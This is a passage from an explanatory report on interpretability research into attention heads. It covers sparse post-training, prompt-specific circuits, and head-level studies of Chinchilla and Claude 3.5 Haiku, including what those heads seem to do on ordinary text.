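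A single edge can also depend on dozens of attention components, according to *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). The paper proposes training a finished model further so that its attention uses fewer connections while its performance is preserved. The resulting circuit is simpler, but the modified model may no longer work like the original. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* leaves the model unchanged and needs only one run of it. It looks for the small part of the residual stream that makes a head attend to a particular token. Each circuit applies to a single prompt, so a head that is dormant on one prompt can still belong to the circuit for another.

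### What researchers have published on closed models

Chinchilla 70B was never publicly released, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it. The readily available detailed head-level work on closed commercial models comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Besides the attribution graphs, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width, including how attention heads transform its internal count of characters.

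Luger and colleagues examined a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example when it classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general function but are not certain. Lieberum and colleagues did not test the correct letter heads in Chinchilla on ordinary text, so those heads may also do more than their name suggests.

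A clear result on controlled prompts may explain only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text, many of its attention patterns did not clearly fit this rule.

Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. None of these studies measured what fraction of its heads Claude 3.5 Haiku could lose, so they give no such figure for a closed commercial model.
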